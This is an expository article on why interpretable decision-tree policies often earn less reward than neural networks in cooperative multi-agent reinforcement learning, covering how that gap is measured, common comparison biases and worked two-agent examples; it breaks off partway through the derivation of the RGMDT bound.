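# The performance gap between interpretable and black-box policies in cooperative reinforcement learning

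## Cooperative tasks, neural networks and policies a person can read

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards that depend on what happens, and adjusts its choices over many attempts to get more reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once and share one reward. The agents might be traffic lights along the same road or two cooks in a video-game kitchen. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

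An agent's policy is usually a neural network, which has thousands to millions of parameters according to *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025). Nobody can follow a decision by reading those numbers, so researchers call such a policy a black box. With an interpretable policy, such as a small decision tree or a short program, a person can trace every decision. Teams of trees often earn less reward than teams of networks on the same task, and this difference is the performance gap.

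The performance gap can sometimes be avoided when an agent acts alone. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted roughly 40,000 small policies to trained networks on single-agent benchmarks and found that a more readable policy did not always earn less reward. A tree gave the best trade-off between reward and readability on the Atari game Pong, and a compact network gave the best trade-off on Lunar Lander. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, where the agent's input is 180 numbers. Cooperative tasks add a difficulty that these games lack, because an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do.

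### The team Markov game

The usual formal model is the Markov game, here in the version that Chen and colleagues use, with a reward for the whole team. Take a single team of $N$ agents. At each time step the world is in some state $s$. Agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$, a list of features such as its own velocity and the relative positions of nearby objects, and its policy picks an action, $a_i = \pi_i(o_i)$. All agents act simultaneously. The state and the joint action together determine the probability of each next state, $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, and a reward $R(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, one number for the whole team. The return is the total over an episode:

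$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{N,t})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Below 1, it makes later rewards count for less.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes a closely related model. The task is cooperative because the agents share a reward, but each agent has only a local view and must act on its own information. Computing an optimal policy takes time polynomial in the size of the problem for one controller that observes the full state, but roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case for several agents with partial views.

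In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) analyse a toy game that isolates how teammates depend on each other. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if all the picks match and nothing otherwise. With two agents, let $p$ be the probability that the partner picks 1. Picking 1 then earns $p$ on average and picking 0 earns $1-p$, so the right choice depends on whether $p is above or below one half, not on anything in the agent's own situation.

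Learning also becomes harder. Lowe and colleagues show that when all $N$ agents start by choosing actions at random, the chance that a single sample pushes the policies in the right direction falls in proportion to $0.5^N$. Going from two agents to ten cuts it by a factor of 256. Each agent's teammates are also still learning, so an action that led to high reward early in training may not do so later. A similar problem can arise when a tree replaces one agent's network, because the remaining networks learned to act alongside the old teammate. If the tree acts differently, their choices may no longer be right.

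### Training together, acting apart

The common remedy uses the Q-function, which gives the expected return of an action. In a team, its input is the joint action, so $Q^{\pi}(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ is the expected return if the agents take these actions in state $s$ and then follow their policies $\pi$.

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a_1, \dots, a_N) = R(s, a_1, \dots, a_N) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

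Here $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the expected return from the next state onward. In the two-agent matching game, Q equals 1 for the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 1) and (1, 0).

Lowe and colleagues' method, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), trains two networks for each agent. The critic estimates Q from the observations and actions of all the agents, while the actor, which is the policy, receives only the agent's own observation. Because the critic's input includes every agent's actions, a teammate's change of policy no longer appears as an unexplained change in the environment. After training, the actors run without the critics. Several of the tree experiments in this field use networks trained with MADDPG.

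In centralised training with decentralised execution, agents train with shared information and act without it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach to cooperative tasks. Amato writes that, as far as he knows, nobody has defined it formally. He applies the term to any method that uses information or coordination during learning that the agents lack when they act.

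A tree replaces the actor, so it has to choose from the same local observation, whatever information the critic had during training. The comparison can still be uneven if the network has memory and the tree does not. Amato warns that a policy based on the current observation alone can be arbitrarily worse than one that also uses the history, though it can do well where the history adds little. The networks in the experiments of Lowe and colleagues have no memory either, so a tree that copies one of them is not at this disadvantage.

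### The same decision as a network and as a tree

Suppose two agents stand on a line with a target at each end, and the team earns its reward when each target has an agent on it. One agent observes a single number $d$, its teammate's position relative to its own, which is positive when the teammate is to the right. The agent should go left if $d$ is positive and right otherwise.

A tiny neural network for this choice, with weights invented for the illustration, could compute two intermediate values,

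$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 1.3d + 0.2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ -0.9d + 0.1)$$

and from them a score for each action:

$$\text{left} = 1.1h_1 - 0.7h_2, \qquad \text{right} = -0.4h_1 + 1.2h_2$$

The agent takes the action with the higher score. At $d = 0.5$, the scores are 0.935 for left and −0.34 for right, so it goes left. At $d = -0.5$, they are −0.385 and 0.66, so it goes right. The switch happens near $d = -0.03$, but a reader has to solve for that value, even though this network has only eight weights and one input.

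A decision tree for the same choice:

```
if d <= 0: go right
otherwise: go left
```

The two policies disagree only in the sliver between −0.03 and 0.

A decision tree is a chain of yes/no tests on input features that ends in a leaf naming an action. In an ordinary tree, each test compares one feature with a threshold, as above. Oblique trees test a weighted sum of several features instead, which lets each test express more but makes it harder to understand. The programs in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) are oblique trees.

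The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests between the top and a leaf. Each test has two outcomes, so a tree of depth two has at most four leaves, one of depth four has at most 16, and one of depth six has at most 64. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), by its own account the first work to copy multi-agent networks into trees, limits depth to six. One of its trees, only two tests deep, steers an agent towards one of the landmarks in a navigation task. Chen and colleagues limit depth to four in their main experiments.

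### What makes a tree readable, and who needs it to be

Milani and colleagues give the standard case for small trees, which is that a person can take in the whole tree at once, explain its parts separately and verify it. Trees that test one feature at a time are easier to understand because each test is about something a person can name, such as the distance to a landmark. Each decision also follows a single path, so in a tree of depth four a reader checks at most four comparisons and can ignore the other branches.

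Following one decision is different from understanding a whole policy, and Kohler and colleagues measure the two separately. They use the time a policy takes to compute an action as the measure for following a decision, and the length of the policy written out as plain code as the measure for understanding the whole. Trees computed actions faster than networks, but a network could be shorter than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A very deep tree may well be harder to read from end to end than a compact network.

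The practical reason people give most often for wanting readable policies is to check them before deployment. Kohler and colleagues give an example from Lunar Lander, where a solver can search for a state close to the ground in which the policy would push the craft downwards. If no such state exists, the policy is safe in that respect. Earlier researchers reported that trees are faster to verify than networks and took this as a sign that trees are more interpretable. Kohler and colleagues are unconvinced because the two kinds of policy need very different verification software.

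Another reason to want a readable policy is to be able to correct it. Someone who finds a fault in a tree can change the branch responsible and leave the rest alone. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a branch that could make an agent in the cooking game Overcooked-AI pick up a dish while there was still useful work to do at the pot. After repairs to the tree, the average score rose from 160.0 to 186.7. An automated summariser found the branch, so the example shows that faults in a tree can be local and fixable, but not that a person would have spotted this one.

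A person who works alongside an agent or supervises it needs some idea of what it will do next. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people understood and trusted reinforcement-learning agents less than simpler ones, even when the learned agents performed better.

One can keep the network and explain its decisions afterwards, but *SPOT* (2025), a paper on optimising tree policies, argues that such explanations can be incomplete or misleading. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) try a middle way for cooperative agents in *Escaping Local Views*. They argue that networks with memory give little insight into the information behind a decision, so they have each agent extract a small set of meaningful concepts from its observations and base its choice on those.

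Researchers seldom test whether people can read these policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 238 papers squarely within the field, 55 of which ran a user study. Milani and colleagues cap the depth of their trees because small trees are considered interpretable. Chen and colleagues evaluate theirs by reward and the computing resources used, with no human readers. Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found trees easier than networks or weighted sums, but they add that the field has no agreed definition or metric for an interpretable policy. In most work on cooperative trees, "interpretable" therefore means small enough that a person could presumably trace the policy.

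### Two routes to an interpretable policy

One way to get a tree policy is distillation, in which researchers train a network as usual (the expert) and then fit a tree (the student) to reproduce its actions. The other is to train the tree directly on the reward. *SPOT* explains that the gradient methods used to train networks do not carry over to trees, because a tree's output jumps at each threshold and stays flat in between.

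Saulières lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that copy an existing policy into a readable form. Ten of the direct works and 17 of the copying works use decision trees, and of those 17 only *MAVIPER* deals with several agents. His search stopped at 2024, so it misses Chen and colleagues, but the evidence on decision trees in cooperative tasks does come from few papers.

### The test tasks

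Those papers use the same few tasks. The oldest are the particle-world tasks that Lowe and colleagues used, in which simple agents move in two dimensions.

In cooperative navigation, a team of usually three agents must cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding, and no agent is assigned a particular landmark. *Coding for Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a reward that depends on how close any agent is to each landmark, with a penalty for collisions, so a second agent at the same landmark is redundant.

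In physical deception, two defenders face an adversary. The defenders know which of two landmarks is the target, but the adversary does not. The defenders do best to split up and cover both landmarks so that their movements don't reveal the target.

In predator-prey, slower predators chase faster prey around obstacles. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (2019) defines the predators' reward as the number of times they touch the prey. Milani and colleagues use two predators and two prey. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Generative Inference* (2019) found that when agents could observe only what was near them, coordination was hardest to learn in predator-prey and easiest in cooperative navigation.

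The traffic tasks run in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on copies of real German roads. Each agent controls one intersection and chooses which lanes get a green light to keep queues short. The Cologne corridor has three intersections and 4,494 vehicles in a morning rush hour, and the Ingolstadt corridor has seven intersections and 3,031 vehicles in an afternoon hour.

In StarCraft II micromanagement, each agent controls one unit in a small battle against units controlled by the game's built-in AI. An agent observes only what is within its unit's sight range. The team shares a reward for dealing damage and winning. Concentrating fire on one enemy at a time is often effective.

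In Overcooked-AI, two cooks share a cramped kitchen, where they must put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve the soup. A decision tree for this game can work with a short list of facts: what each cook is holding, how many onions are in each pot, and whether a pot is idle, cooking or ready. The tree often chooses among macro-actions, high-level steps such as "fetch an onion", and a planner turns each one into single moves. The other cook may be a second program or a person.

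## How the lost reward is measured

The test tasks keep score in different units, from points for soup to the length of a traffic queue. Write $U(\pi)$ for a team's average score over many episodes when its agents follow the policies $\pi$. The score can be the return or something easier to interpret, such as the share of episodes in which the team succeeds. With $\pi^*$ for the team of experts and $\hat\pi$ for the team of trees, the simplest measure of the performance gap is the absolute difference:

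$$D = U(\pi^*) - U(\hat\pi)$$

Dividing by the experts' score gives the relative loss:

$$L = \frac{U(\pi^*) - U(\hat\pi)}{U(\pi^*)}$$

The absolute difference in reward between the two policies is in the task's own units, so a loss of 20 points in a cooking task can't be compared with a loss of 20 cars at a junction. The relative loss, which is the difference divided by the black-box policy's reward, allows such comparisons, but it depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If a neural network earns 100 and a decision tree earns 80, the relative loss is 20%. If every episode also gave a bonus of 100 points regardless of what the agents did, the scores would be 200 and 180 and the relative loss would fall to 10%, although neither policy had changed.

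Negative returns cause more trouble. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) copies single-agent networks into simpler policies and reports each copy's return as a percentage of the network's. On Lunar Lander, one linear formula scores −1,471%, from which a reader can learn little except that it failed. Milani and colleagues use $\big||A|-|B|\big|/A$ for rewards that may be negative. If $A$ is the expert's reward and equals −100, trees that earn −80 and −120 both get −0.2, although the first is better than the expert and the second is worse. The absolute difference is safer in such cases.

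### One tree among experts, or a whole team of trees

For teams, Milani and colleagues define two ratios. The individual performance ratio replaces only agent $i$ with its tree and leaves everyone else, written $-i$, as an expert:

$$\text{individual ratio}_i = \frac{U(\hat\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i})}{U(\pi^*)}$$

The joint performance ratio replaces every member of the team:

$$\text{joint ratio} = \frac{U(\hat\pi_1, \dots, \hat\pi_N)}{U(\pi^*)}$$

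Any opponents keep their networks in both cases. A value of 1 means the trees do as well as the experts. The published individual ratios are averages over the agents in a team, so 0.9 for a team of three could mean that each tree lowers the reward a little or that one tree lowers it a lot.

The individual and joint ratios can be far apart. Suppose two agents must cover two landmarks. The experts succeed in all 100 test episodes, because each watches the other and takes the free landmark. Each tree goes to the landmark nearest its starting point. When one tree plays with one expert, the expert adapts and the team succeeds in 96 episodes, so the individual ratio is 0.96. When both agents are trees, neither adapts, so if they start at random places, they head for the same landmark about half the time and the joint ratio is about 0.50.

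If the harm from the two trees were additive, the team would fail in about 8 episodes. It fails in about 50, and the other 42 failures happen only because both agents are trees. The joint ratio is therefore the right measure for deploying a whole team of trees, and the individual ratio is right for replacing a single agent.

The individual ratio can also be low when the trees work well as a team, because they may simply follow a different convention from the experts. In the matching game from the previous section, suppose the experts always pick 1 and the trees always pick 0. A tree paired with an expert earns nothing, but two trees together earn the maximum.

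### Costs, and trees that beat their expert

For some scores, lower is better, so a ratio above 1 means the interpretable policy did worse. In cooperative navigation, Milani and colleagues add up the distance from each landmark to its closest agent. Chen and colleagues use a penalty that also counts collisions, and report 122.67 for the networks and 144.48 for their trees. The ratio is 1.18, which means the trees incur 18% more penalty. Inverting the ratio gives 0.85, which someone might report as a 15% loss. Queue lengths in the traffic tasks need the same care, since shorter queues are better.

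When higher scores are better, a ratio above 1 means that the tree outperformed the network it copied. This can happen because, as Milani and colleagues point out, the ratio compares how well the policies perform in the task, not how similar they are. A tree that departs from the network only where the network is wrong will do better than the network.

Similarity to the original network can be a poor guide to how much return a copy earns. Qian and colleagues copied one Lunar Lander network into a decision tree and a logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs. The tree chose the network's action in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the network's return. The logistic regression chose it in only 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the network's return.

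The choice of score also matters. In physical deception, Milani and colleagues replaced one defender with a tree of depth six. Trees fitted to plain recordings of the expert earned the highest reward, but trees from their MAVIPER method covered both landmarks more often. They attribute this difference to the defenders' reward, which depends partly on how well the adversary plays. Success in covering both landmarks is the better measure here because that is the defenders' task.

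### The measured gap and the cost of legibility

The cost of legibility is the score a team gives up purely because a person must be able to read its policies. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of readable policies, for example all trees of depth four or less, then

$$C = \max_{\pi} U(\pi) - \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{T}} U(\pi)$$

This cost can't be negative, because every readable policy is also a policy. But researchers rarely know either maximum. They compare one trained network with one trained tree, and both may fall short of the best of their kind. If the network falls short by $e$ and the tree by $t$, the measured gap is

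$$D = C - e + t$$

Suppose the best possible policy would score 100 and the best interpretable policy 95, so requiring interpretability loses 5 points. If training produces a neural network that scores 90 and a decision tree that scores 75, the measured gap is 15 points, three times the true loss. If the network had scored only 70, the tree would have scored higher, even though requiring interpretability lowers the best achievable score.

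### Weak experts

A network that plays badly is easy to match, so comparing a tree with a weak network makes the gap look smaller. Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man network took the same action in every recorded state. The tree copied from it was a single leaf and matched it exactly. They rightly treat this result as uninformative.

On the Ingolstadt corridor, Chen and colleagues found shorter queues with trees than with the network the trees had copied. *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*, which introduced these traffic tasks, suggests that earlier learning methods are not robust to realistic junction layouts. This is a reason to doubt that any one trained network is close to the best possible on these roads.

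Hand-written rules are a useful check on the gap between learned policies. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested two cooks programmed with fixed rules for sharing ingredients in one Overcooked-AI kitchen. That pair scored 408, compared with 295 for the paper's network and 171 for its tree. Because the fixed rules beat both learned policies, the 124-point gap between the network and the tree can't be taken as the reward lost to interpretability.

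A fair comparison would require training the network several times, each time until it stops improving. Milani and colleagues trained one expert for each task and then ran each tree method ten times, so their error bars don't include variation between training runs of the expert.

### Unequal training

Training the tree poorly, by contrast, makes the gap look larger. In cooperative navigation, Chen and colleagues also fitted trees only to recordings of the experts, with the same depth limit and number of training episodes as their full method. Those trees had a penalty of about 221, compared with 144 for the trees from the full method and 123 for the networks. The cruder method made the gap more than four times as large, though both sets of trees are presumably about equally easy to read.

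Sometimes the direction of the bias is unclear. Paleja and colleagues trained their tree with a single partner, but trained their network with a population of 96. Training with many partners should help the network work with an unfamiliar one, but about a third of the 96 acted completely at random, and Paleja and colleagues suspect that this taught the network to work alone.

A fair comparison uses the same learning algorithm, partners and number of episodes for the interpretable and black-box policies. When the interpretable policy is a decision tree copied from an expert, a good control is a small network copied from the same expert in the same way. If the small network loses as much reward as the tree, the loss probably comes from the copying. Kohler and colleagues have this control for single-agent tasks, since they fitted compact networks as well as trees.

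*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) isolates the effect of size by starting from a distilled tree, cutting it back step by step, and measuring the return after each cut under identical conditions. Researchers should measure the return of the same tree they expect people to read. Qian and colleagues print their trees cut to depth three for readability but report returns for the full trees, which understates how much reward is lost by making the trees readable.

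### Features and macro-actions

Hand-made features and macro-actions tend to narrow the gap if only the tree has them, because they leave less for the policy to do. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, the tree picks only macro-actions, and the instructions for turning it into code rule out moves and locations. Comparing such a tree with a network that must steer square by square would credit the tree with navigation done by the planner.

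The bias reverses if the tree gets less information than the network. Milani and colleagues note that their methods can work in some tasks where the expert and the tree use different features, so readers need to check which features each one used.

Giving both policies the same simplified input is fairer, but it can still change the measured gap. In predator-prey, Milani and colleagues reduce relative positions to their signs, so the input can show that the prey is to an agent's left but not how far away it is. A network might have used the exact distances better than a small tree could, in which case the simplification narrows the gap.

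A readable policy can also depend on features that are themselves unreadable. The Atari trees of Qian and colleagues test 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. A person can check whether feature 13 is above 0.81, but the feature has no name or obvious meaning. On Ms. Pac-Man, these trees almost exactly matched two of the networks they copied, but much of the decision still happens inside a network.

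A fair comparison gives the tree and the network the same observations and actions. Ideally, it also includes a network given the raw observations, to show how much simplifying the observations reduces the reward.

### Picking the best of many students

Distillation usually produces a series of students, and researchers keep the one that scores best on validation runs, which favours the tree. Chen and colleagues, for example, choose among the students from 100 rounds of training.

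The first is luck. Suppose all 100 students are equally good, each gets 50 validation runs, and single-run scores have a standard deviation of 10. Each student's average then has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{50} \approx 1.4$. The highest of 100 such averages will be about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the winner looks 3.5 points better than it is. Scoring the winner on fresh runs removes this error. Chen and colleagues base their reported scores on ten episodes run with the final students.

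The tree's other advantage remains even when it is evaluated on fresh runs. If the students really differ in quality, the tree is the best of 100 candidates, while the network may come from a single training run. Picking the best student is a reasonable part of a method, because that is the one people would deploy. But a fair comparison would also pick the best of the network's saved versions, using the same number of validation runs.

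### The partner in the test

Policies tend to do best with the partners they trained with. Paleja and colleagues took their simulated scores from 50 episodes with the training partner, so both policies would probably score lower with an unfamiliar one. The tree had trained with only one partner, so its score may fall further than the black-box policy's, which would mean the simulated gap is too small.

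The measured gap also depends on the opponents. Milani and colleagues tested predators against different prey. Predators with trees of depth four made 1.04 times as many catches as network predators against one kind of tree-controlled prey, but only 0.41 times as many against another kind.

When the partner is a person, the measured gap can be biased in either direction. A good player may make up for a weak teammate, which narrows the gap, or may fail to work out what the teammate is doing, which widens it. People may also play differently if they can see the policy. Paleja and colleagues isolated this effect by having two groups of ten people play with the same tree but letting only one group see it. Any difference beyond chance would have to come from seeing the tree.

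A fair test pairs the tree and the network with the same partners, chosen so that neither policy has played with them before, and reports the scores for each kind of partner separately. When the partners are people, the instructions and the amount of practice are also the same for both policies.

### Questions to ask of each result

- Did a tree replace one agent or the whole team?
- How good was the network, compared with other networks or a simple hand-written rule?
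- Did the tree and the network have the same training, observations and actions?
- How many candidates did the researchers choose from, and did they score the winner on fresh runs?
- Who was the partner in the test, and had either policy trained with it?
- Is the tree that earned the score small enough to read, and do its features mean anything to a person?

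## Why a small tree can fall short of a network

A decision tree may earn less reward than a neural network for three reasons. It may have too few tests to express what the network does. Its input features may be poorly suited to its tests. And when several trees act as a team, their mistakes can interact, so the team loses much more reward than each tree's error rate would suggest. The respective remedies are a deeper tree, a better feature, and a training method that fits the trees to each other.

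### Two agents and two landmarks

All three problems appear in an example small enough to work out by hand. Two agents stand on a line at positions $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. One landmark is at 0 and the other is at 1, and the team succeeds if the agents cover both. Each agent observes both positions and chooses a landmark once, at the start.

The expert sends whichever agent is on the left to 0 and the other to 1. This always covers both landmarks with the least total travel. The left agent travels $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and the right agent travels $1 - \max(x_1, x_2)$, so the total is $1 - |x_1 - x_2|$. Swapping the landmarks would add $2|x_1 - x_2|$. Two random points on the line are on average 1/3 apart, so the expert's mean total travel is 2/3.

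### What a few tests can express

The possible pairs of positions form a square, with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical axis. The expert's decision changes along the diagonal, where $x_1 = x_2$. An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, so every cut is parallel to a side of the square. A finite number of these cuts can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

Suppose agent 1 makes a single test and goes to 0 if its own position is below 0.5. When $x_1$ is below 0.5, it agrees with the expert only if the other agent is further right. The probability of both is

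$$\int_0^{0.5} (1 - x)\, dx = 0.375$$

The other half of the line contributes the same amount by symmetry, so the agent copies the expert 75% of the time. Moving the threshold does not help, because an agent with a threshold at $t$ disagrees with the expert with probability $t^2/2 + (1-t)^2/2$, which is smallest at $t = 0.5$.

A second level of tests raises agreement to 87.5%. If $x_1$ is below 0.5, the tree tests whether $x_2$ is above 0.25, and otherwise whether $x_2$ is above 0.75. Further levels can divide $x_1$ into more equal strips, with one test of $x_2$ in each. A tree of depth $d$ built this way disagrees with the expert with probability $1/2^{d+1}$, which is about 3% at depth four and 0.8% at depth six. Each extra level halves the error but doubles the number of leaves. All of these leaves are needed to approximate one diagonal boundary between two features. Real observations contain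 many more features, and a tree of depth six can use at most six of them in any one decision.

More depth doesn't help if the missing information is in the past, because a plain tree always gives the same action for the same observation. Suppose the agents could observe each other only at the first step but had to choose a direction at every step. At later steps, an agent at 0.4 couldn't tell whether its teammate had started to its left or right. It would need a record of the earlier observation, either as an extra feature or in a recurrent tree (covered later with direct training). The tree's lack of memory widens the gap only when the network has memory.

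A task often doesn't require matching the expert in every state. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot on a hillside grid. The robot must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of making it slide south instead. A tree that reproduces the optimal policy exactly has 33 nodes, counting both tests and leaves. Leaving out states that the robot never reaches under that policy, along with similar simplifications, cuts the tree to 21 nodes with no loss in performance. If the probability of success may fall by up to 0.001, a five-node tree is enough. It sends the robot up to the top edge, right to the border, then down.

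Kinská and colleagues found that nearly half of their benchmarks needed only a single-node tree once they allowed a loss of 0.01. Such a tree selects the same action wherever it is available and a random action elsewhere. This result depends as much on the benchmarks as on the trees, but it shows that the size of a tree that copies a policy exactly is a poor guide to the size a task needs.

A small tree also has to use its few tests on the right states. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) compares two ways to produce small trees in 13 single-agent environments. VIPER, the method that Milani and colleagues extended to teams, fits a tree to an expert that has no size limit. OMDT searches directly for the tree of limited depth with the highest return. After two hours, OMDT's trees did better in 11 of the 13 environments. The paper's explanation is that VIPER's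 trees used tests to copy the expert's behavior in states that a simpler policy never reaches.

Small trees with higher returns existed in those 11 environments, but copying the expert did not find them, so that part of the published gap comes from the tree's training shortfall $t$, not the cost of legibility $C$. Direct search takes a lot of computation, however. After five minutes, OMDT often still trailed VIPER, and according to Kinská and colleagues it does not scale beyond depth three.

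Recent single-agent results show no single size at which trees catch up with networks. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts from trees with up to 1,024 leaves, far too many for a person to take in. These trees roughly matched or beat their networks on eight of ten tasks, but earned only 56% of the network's reward on HalfCheetah and 46% on Walker2d, two simulated walking robots. On one version of Lunar Lander, the tree earned 90% of the network's reward at 1,024 leaves, between 52% and 62% when pruned to around 120, and 78% at 32. Scores varied so much between episodes that the recovery at 32 leaves may be partly noise. Qian and colleagues report full-size trees that kept 99% and 103% of the return of two networks on the Atari game RoadRunner, but between 46% and 82% on Lunar Lander, depending on the algorithm that trained the network. How the tree is made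 also matters. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), trees trained directly on the reward averaged 50.5 nodes after pruning, while hardened soft trees averaged only 16.5 nodes and did very poorly.

### One feature in place of many tests

If the agents receive the difference $x_1 - x_2$ as an input, a tree with two leaves can reproduce the expert exactly by testing whether the difference is below 0. Without that input, a tree with 64 leaves could only approximate the expert. The tree in the first section was short for the same reason, since it had the relative position $d$ as an input.

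An oblique tree gets the same result without a new feature, since it can test a weighted sum of the two positions. In two dimensions the boundary is more complicated, because the best assignment depends on four distances. A single feature would still be enough if it measured the total distance walked under one assignment minus the total under the other. The tree would only have to check the sign of that feature, because a designer who can supply it has already solved most of the problem.

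If adding one feature closes most of the gap at the same depth, the tree needed a suitable input rather than more tests. Finding such a feature usually takes knowledge of the task. Kinská and colleagues automate part of this search by taking candidate tests from the system's written description, so their method requires one.

Better features can also make a leaf count misleading. Kinská and colleagues note that people's understanding of a tree depends on the complexity of its tests as well as their number. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* measures interpretability by the number of leaves but acknowledges that people may find a larger tree with clear features easier to read than a smaller one. A four-leaf tree that tests an agent's position may therefore be much easier to read than a four-leaf tree that tests a weighted sum of 20 inputs.

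### When several trees make mistakes together

Now both agents use the raw positions again, and each has a tree with one test. In the first case, each agent tests its own position and goes to 0 if that position is below 0.5. Each agrees with the expert 75% of the time, as before. But if both start in the same half of the line, they go to the same landmark, so the team covers both landmarks only 50% of the time.

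Now suppose both agents test $x_1$. If $x_1$ is below 0.5, agent 1 goes to 0 and agent 2 goes to 1. Otherwise, agent 1 goes to 1 and agent 2 goes to 0. The agents always choose different landmarks, so coverage is 100%. Each agent still agrees with the expert only 75% of the time, but both depart from the expert in the same cases.

The agents walk a mean total distance of 0.75, slightly more than the optimal 2/3. Agent 1 always goes to the landmark nearest to it, which is 0.25 away on average. Agent 2's destination doesn't depend on its own position, so it walks 0.5 on average. The increase is small because the agents mostly depart from the expert when they are close together, and swapping their destinations then barely changes the total distance.

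More generally, let $e$ be the probability that an agent disagrees with the expert, the same for both agents, and let $b$ be the probability that both disagree at once. If neither disagrees, the team covers both landmarks. If both disagree, they swap landmarks and still cover both. The team fails only when exactly one disagrees, so

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - 2(e - b)$$

With $e = 0.25$, coverage ranges from 50%, if the two agents never disagree with the expert at the same time, to 100%, if their disagreements always coincide. If their errors were independent, it would be 62.5%. Each agent's imitation accuracy therefore does not determine the team's return.

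Replacing one agent at a time would not reveal the difference either. A tree paired with an expert succeeds whenever the tree agrees with the expert, so the individual performance ratio is 0.75 for both designs, even though the joint performance ratio is 0.5 for one design and 1 for the other.

A training method that scores each tree separately cannot distinguish the better pairs of trees from the worse ones. For each agent, testing $x_1$ at 0.5 is as accurate as testing $x_2$ at 0.5, so there are four possible pairs. Two of them always cover both landmarks, and the other two do so half the time. If the method breaks ties at random, chance determines which kind of pair the team gets.

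Deeper trees reduce the problem but don't remove it. The table uses the staircase trees from above. In the "separate" column, each agent's tree splits on that agent's own position before its teammate's. In the "shared" columns, both agents use the same tests, with opposite actions at the leaves.

| Depth | Leaves | Agreement with expert | Coverage, separate tests | Coverage, shared tests | Mean total travel, shared tests |
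|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 75% | 50% | 100% | 0.750 |
| 2 | 4 | 87.5% | 75% | 100% | 0.688 |
| 4 | 16 | 96.9% | 93.8% | 100% | 0.668 |
| 6 | 64 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 100% | 0.667 |

The team needs 16 leaves per agent to reach 94% coverage with separate tests, but only two to reach 100% with shared tests. Small trees can do this task if they are fitted to each other, but results from the separate trees alone would not show that. Experiments that vary only depth, such as those by Chen, Milani and colleagues discussed later, have the same limitation. If return rises with depth, the extra tests may be expressing something new or just making clashes between teammates rarer.

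### RGMDT and its bound on the lost return

One response is to fit each tree to the returns its actions lead to, given what the other trees do. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024) do this in *RGMDT* (return-gap-minimising decision tree) and also try to bound how much return the trees can lose.

The argument starts from the expert's Q-function, the expected return of each joint action. Let $J$ be a policy's average return, $\pi^*$ the expert and $\mathcal{T}^L$ a team of trees with at most $L$ leaves each. In slightly simplified notation,

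$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{T}^L) \le \sum_{o} d(o)\,\big[Q^*(o, a^*) - Q^{\mathcal{T}}(o, a^{\mathcal{T}})\big]$$

Here $o$ is the combined observation of all the agents, $a^*$ and $a^{\mathcal{T}}$ are the actions of the expert and of the trees, and $d(o)$ is how often the team encounters $o$ when it follows the trees. A mistake is therefore weighted by how much it hurts the team's performance and how often it occurs, so choosing a different action from the expert doesn't count against the trees if that action works just as well.

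A tree groups observations, since all those that reach the same leaf must share an action. Suppose two equally common observations reach one leaf, and two actions are available. The actions are worth 1 and 0 for the first observation, and 0 and 1 for the second. Separate leaves would earn 1 on average and a shared leaf earns 0.5, so merging them loses 0.5. If the actions were instead worth 0.8 and 0.2 for the second observation, both observations would have the same best action and merging would lose nothing.

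Extracting a tree thus becomes a problem of clustering observations for which the same actions are good. In a team, each of an agent's observations has a longer list of values, which covers what the teammates might observe and do. Each value is weighted by how likely the teammates' observations are.

Chen, Mei and colleagues compare these lists by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Lists that point in the same direction rank the actions in the same order, whatever their size. Let $\epsilon$ be the average distance between an observation's list and the average list for its group. The part of a list that points in the same direction as the group's average favours the group's action anyway, so only the perpendicular part can cause a loss. If an observation's own distance is $\epsilon_o$, the length of the perpendicular part is at most

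$$Q_{\max}\sqrt{1 - (1 - \epsilon_o)^2} \le Q_{\max}\sqrt{2\epsilon_o}$$

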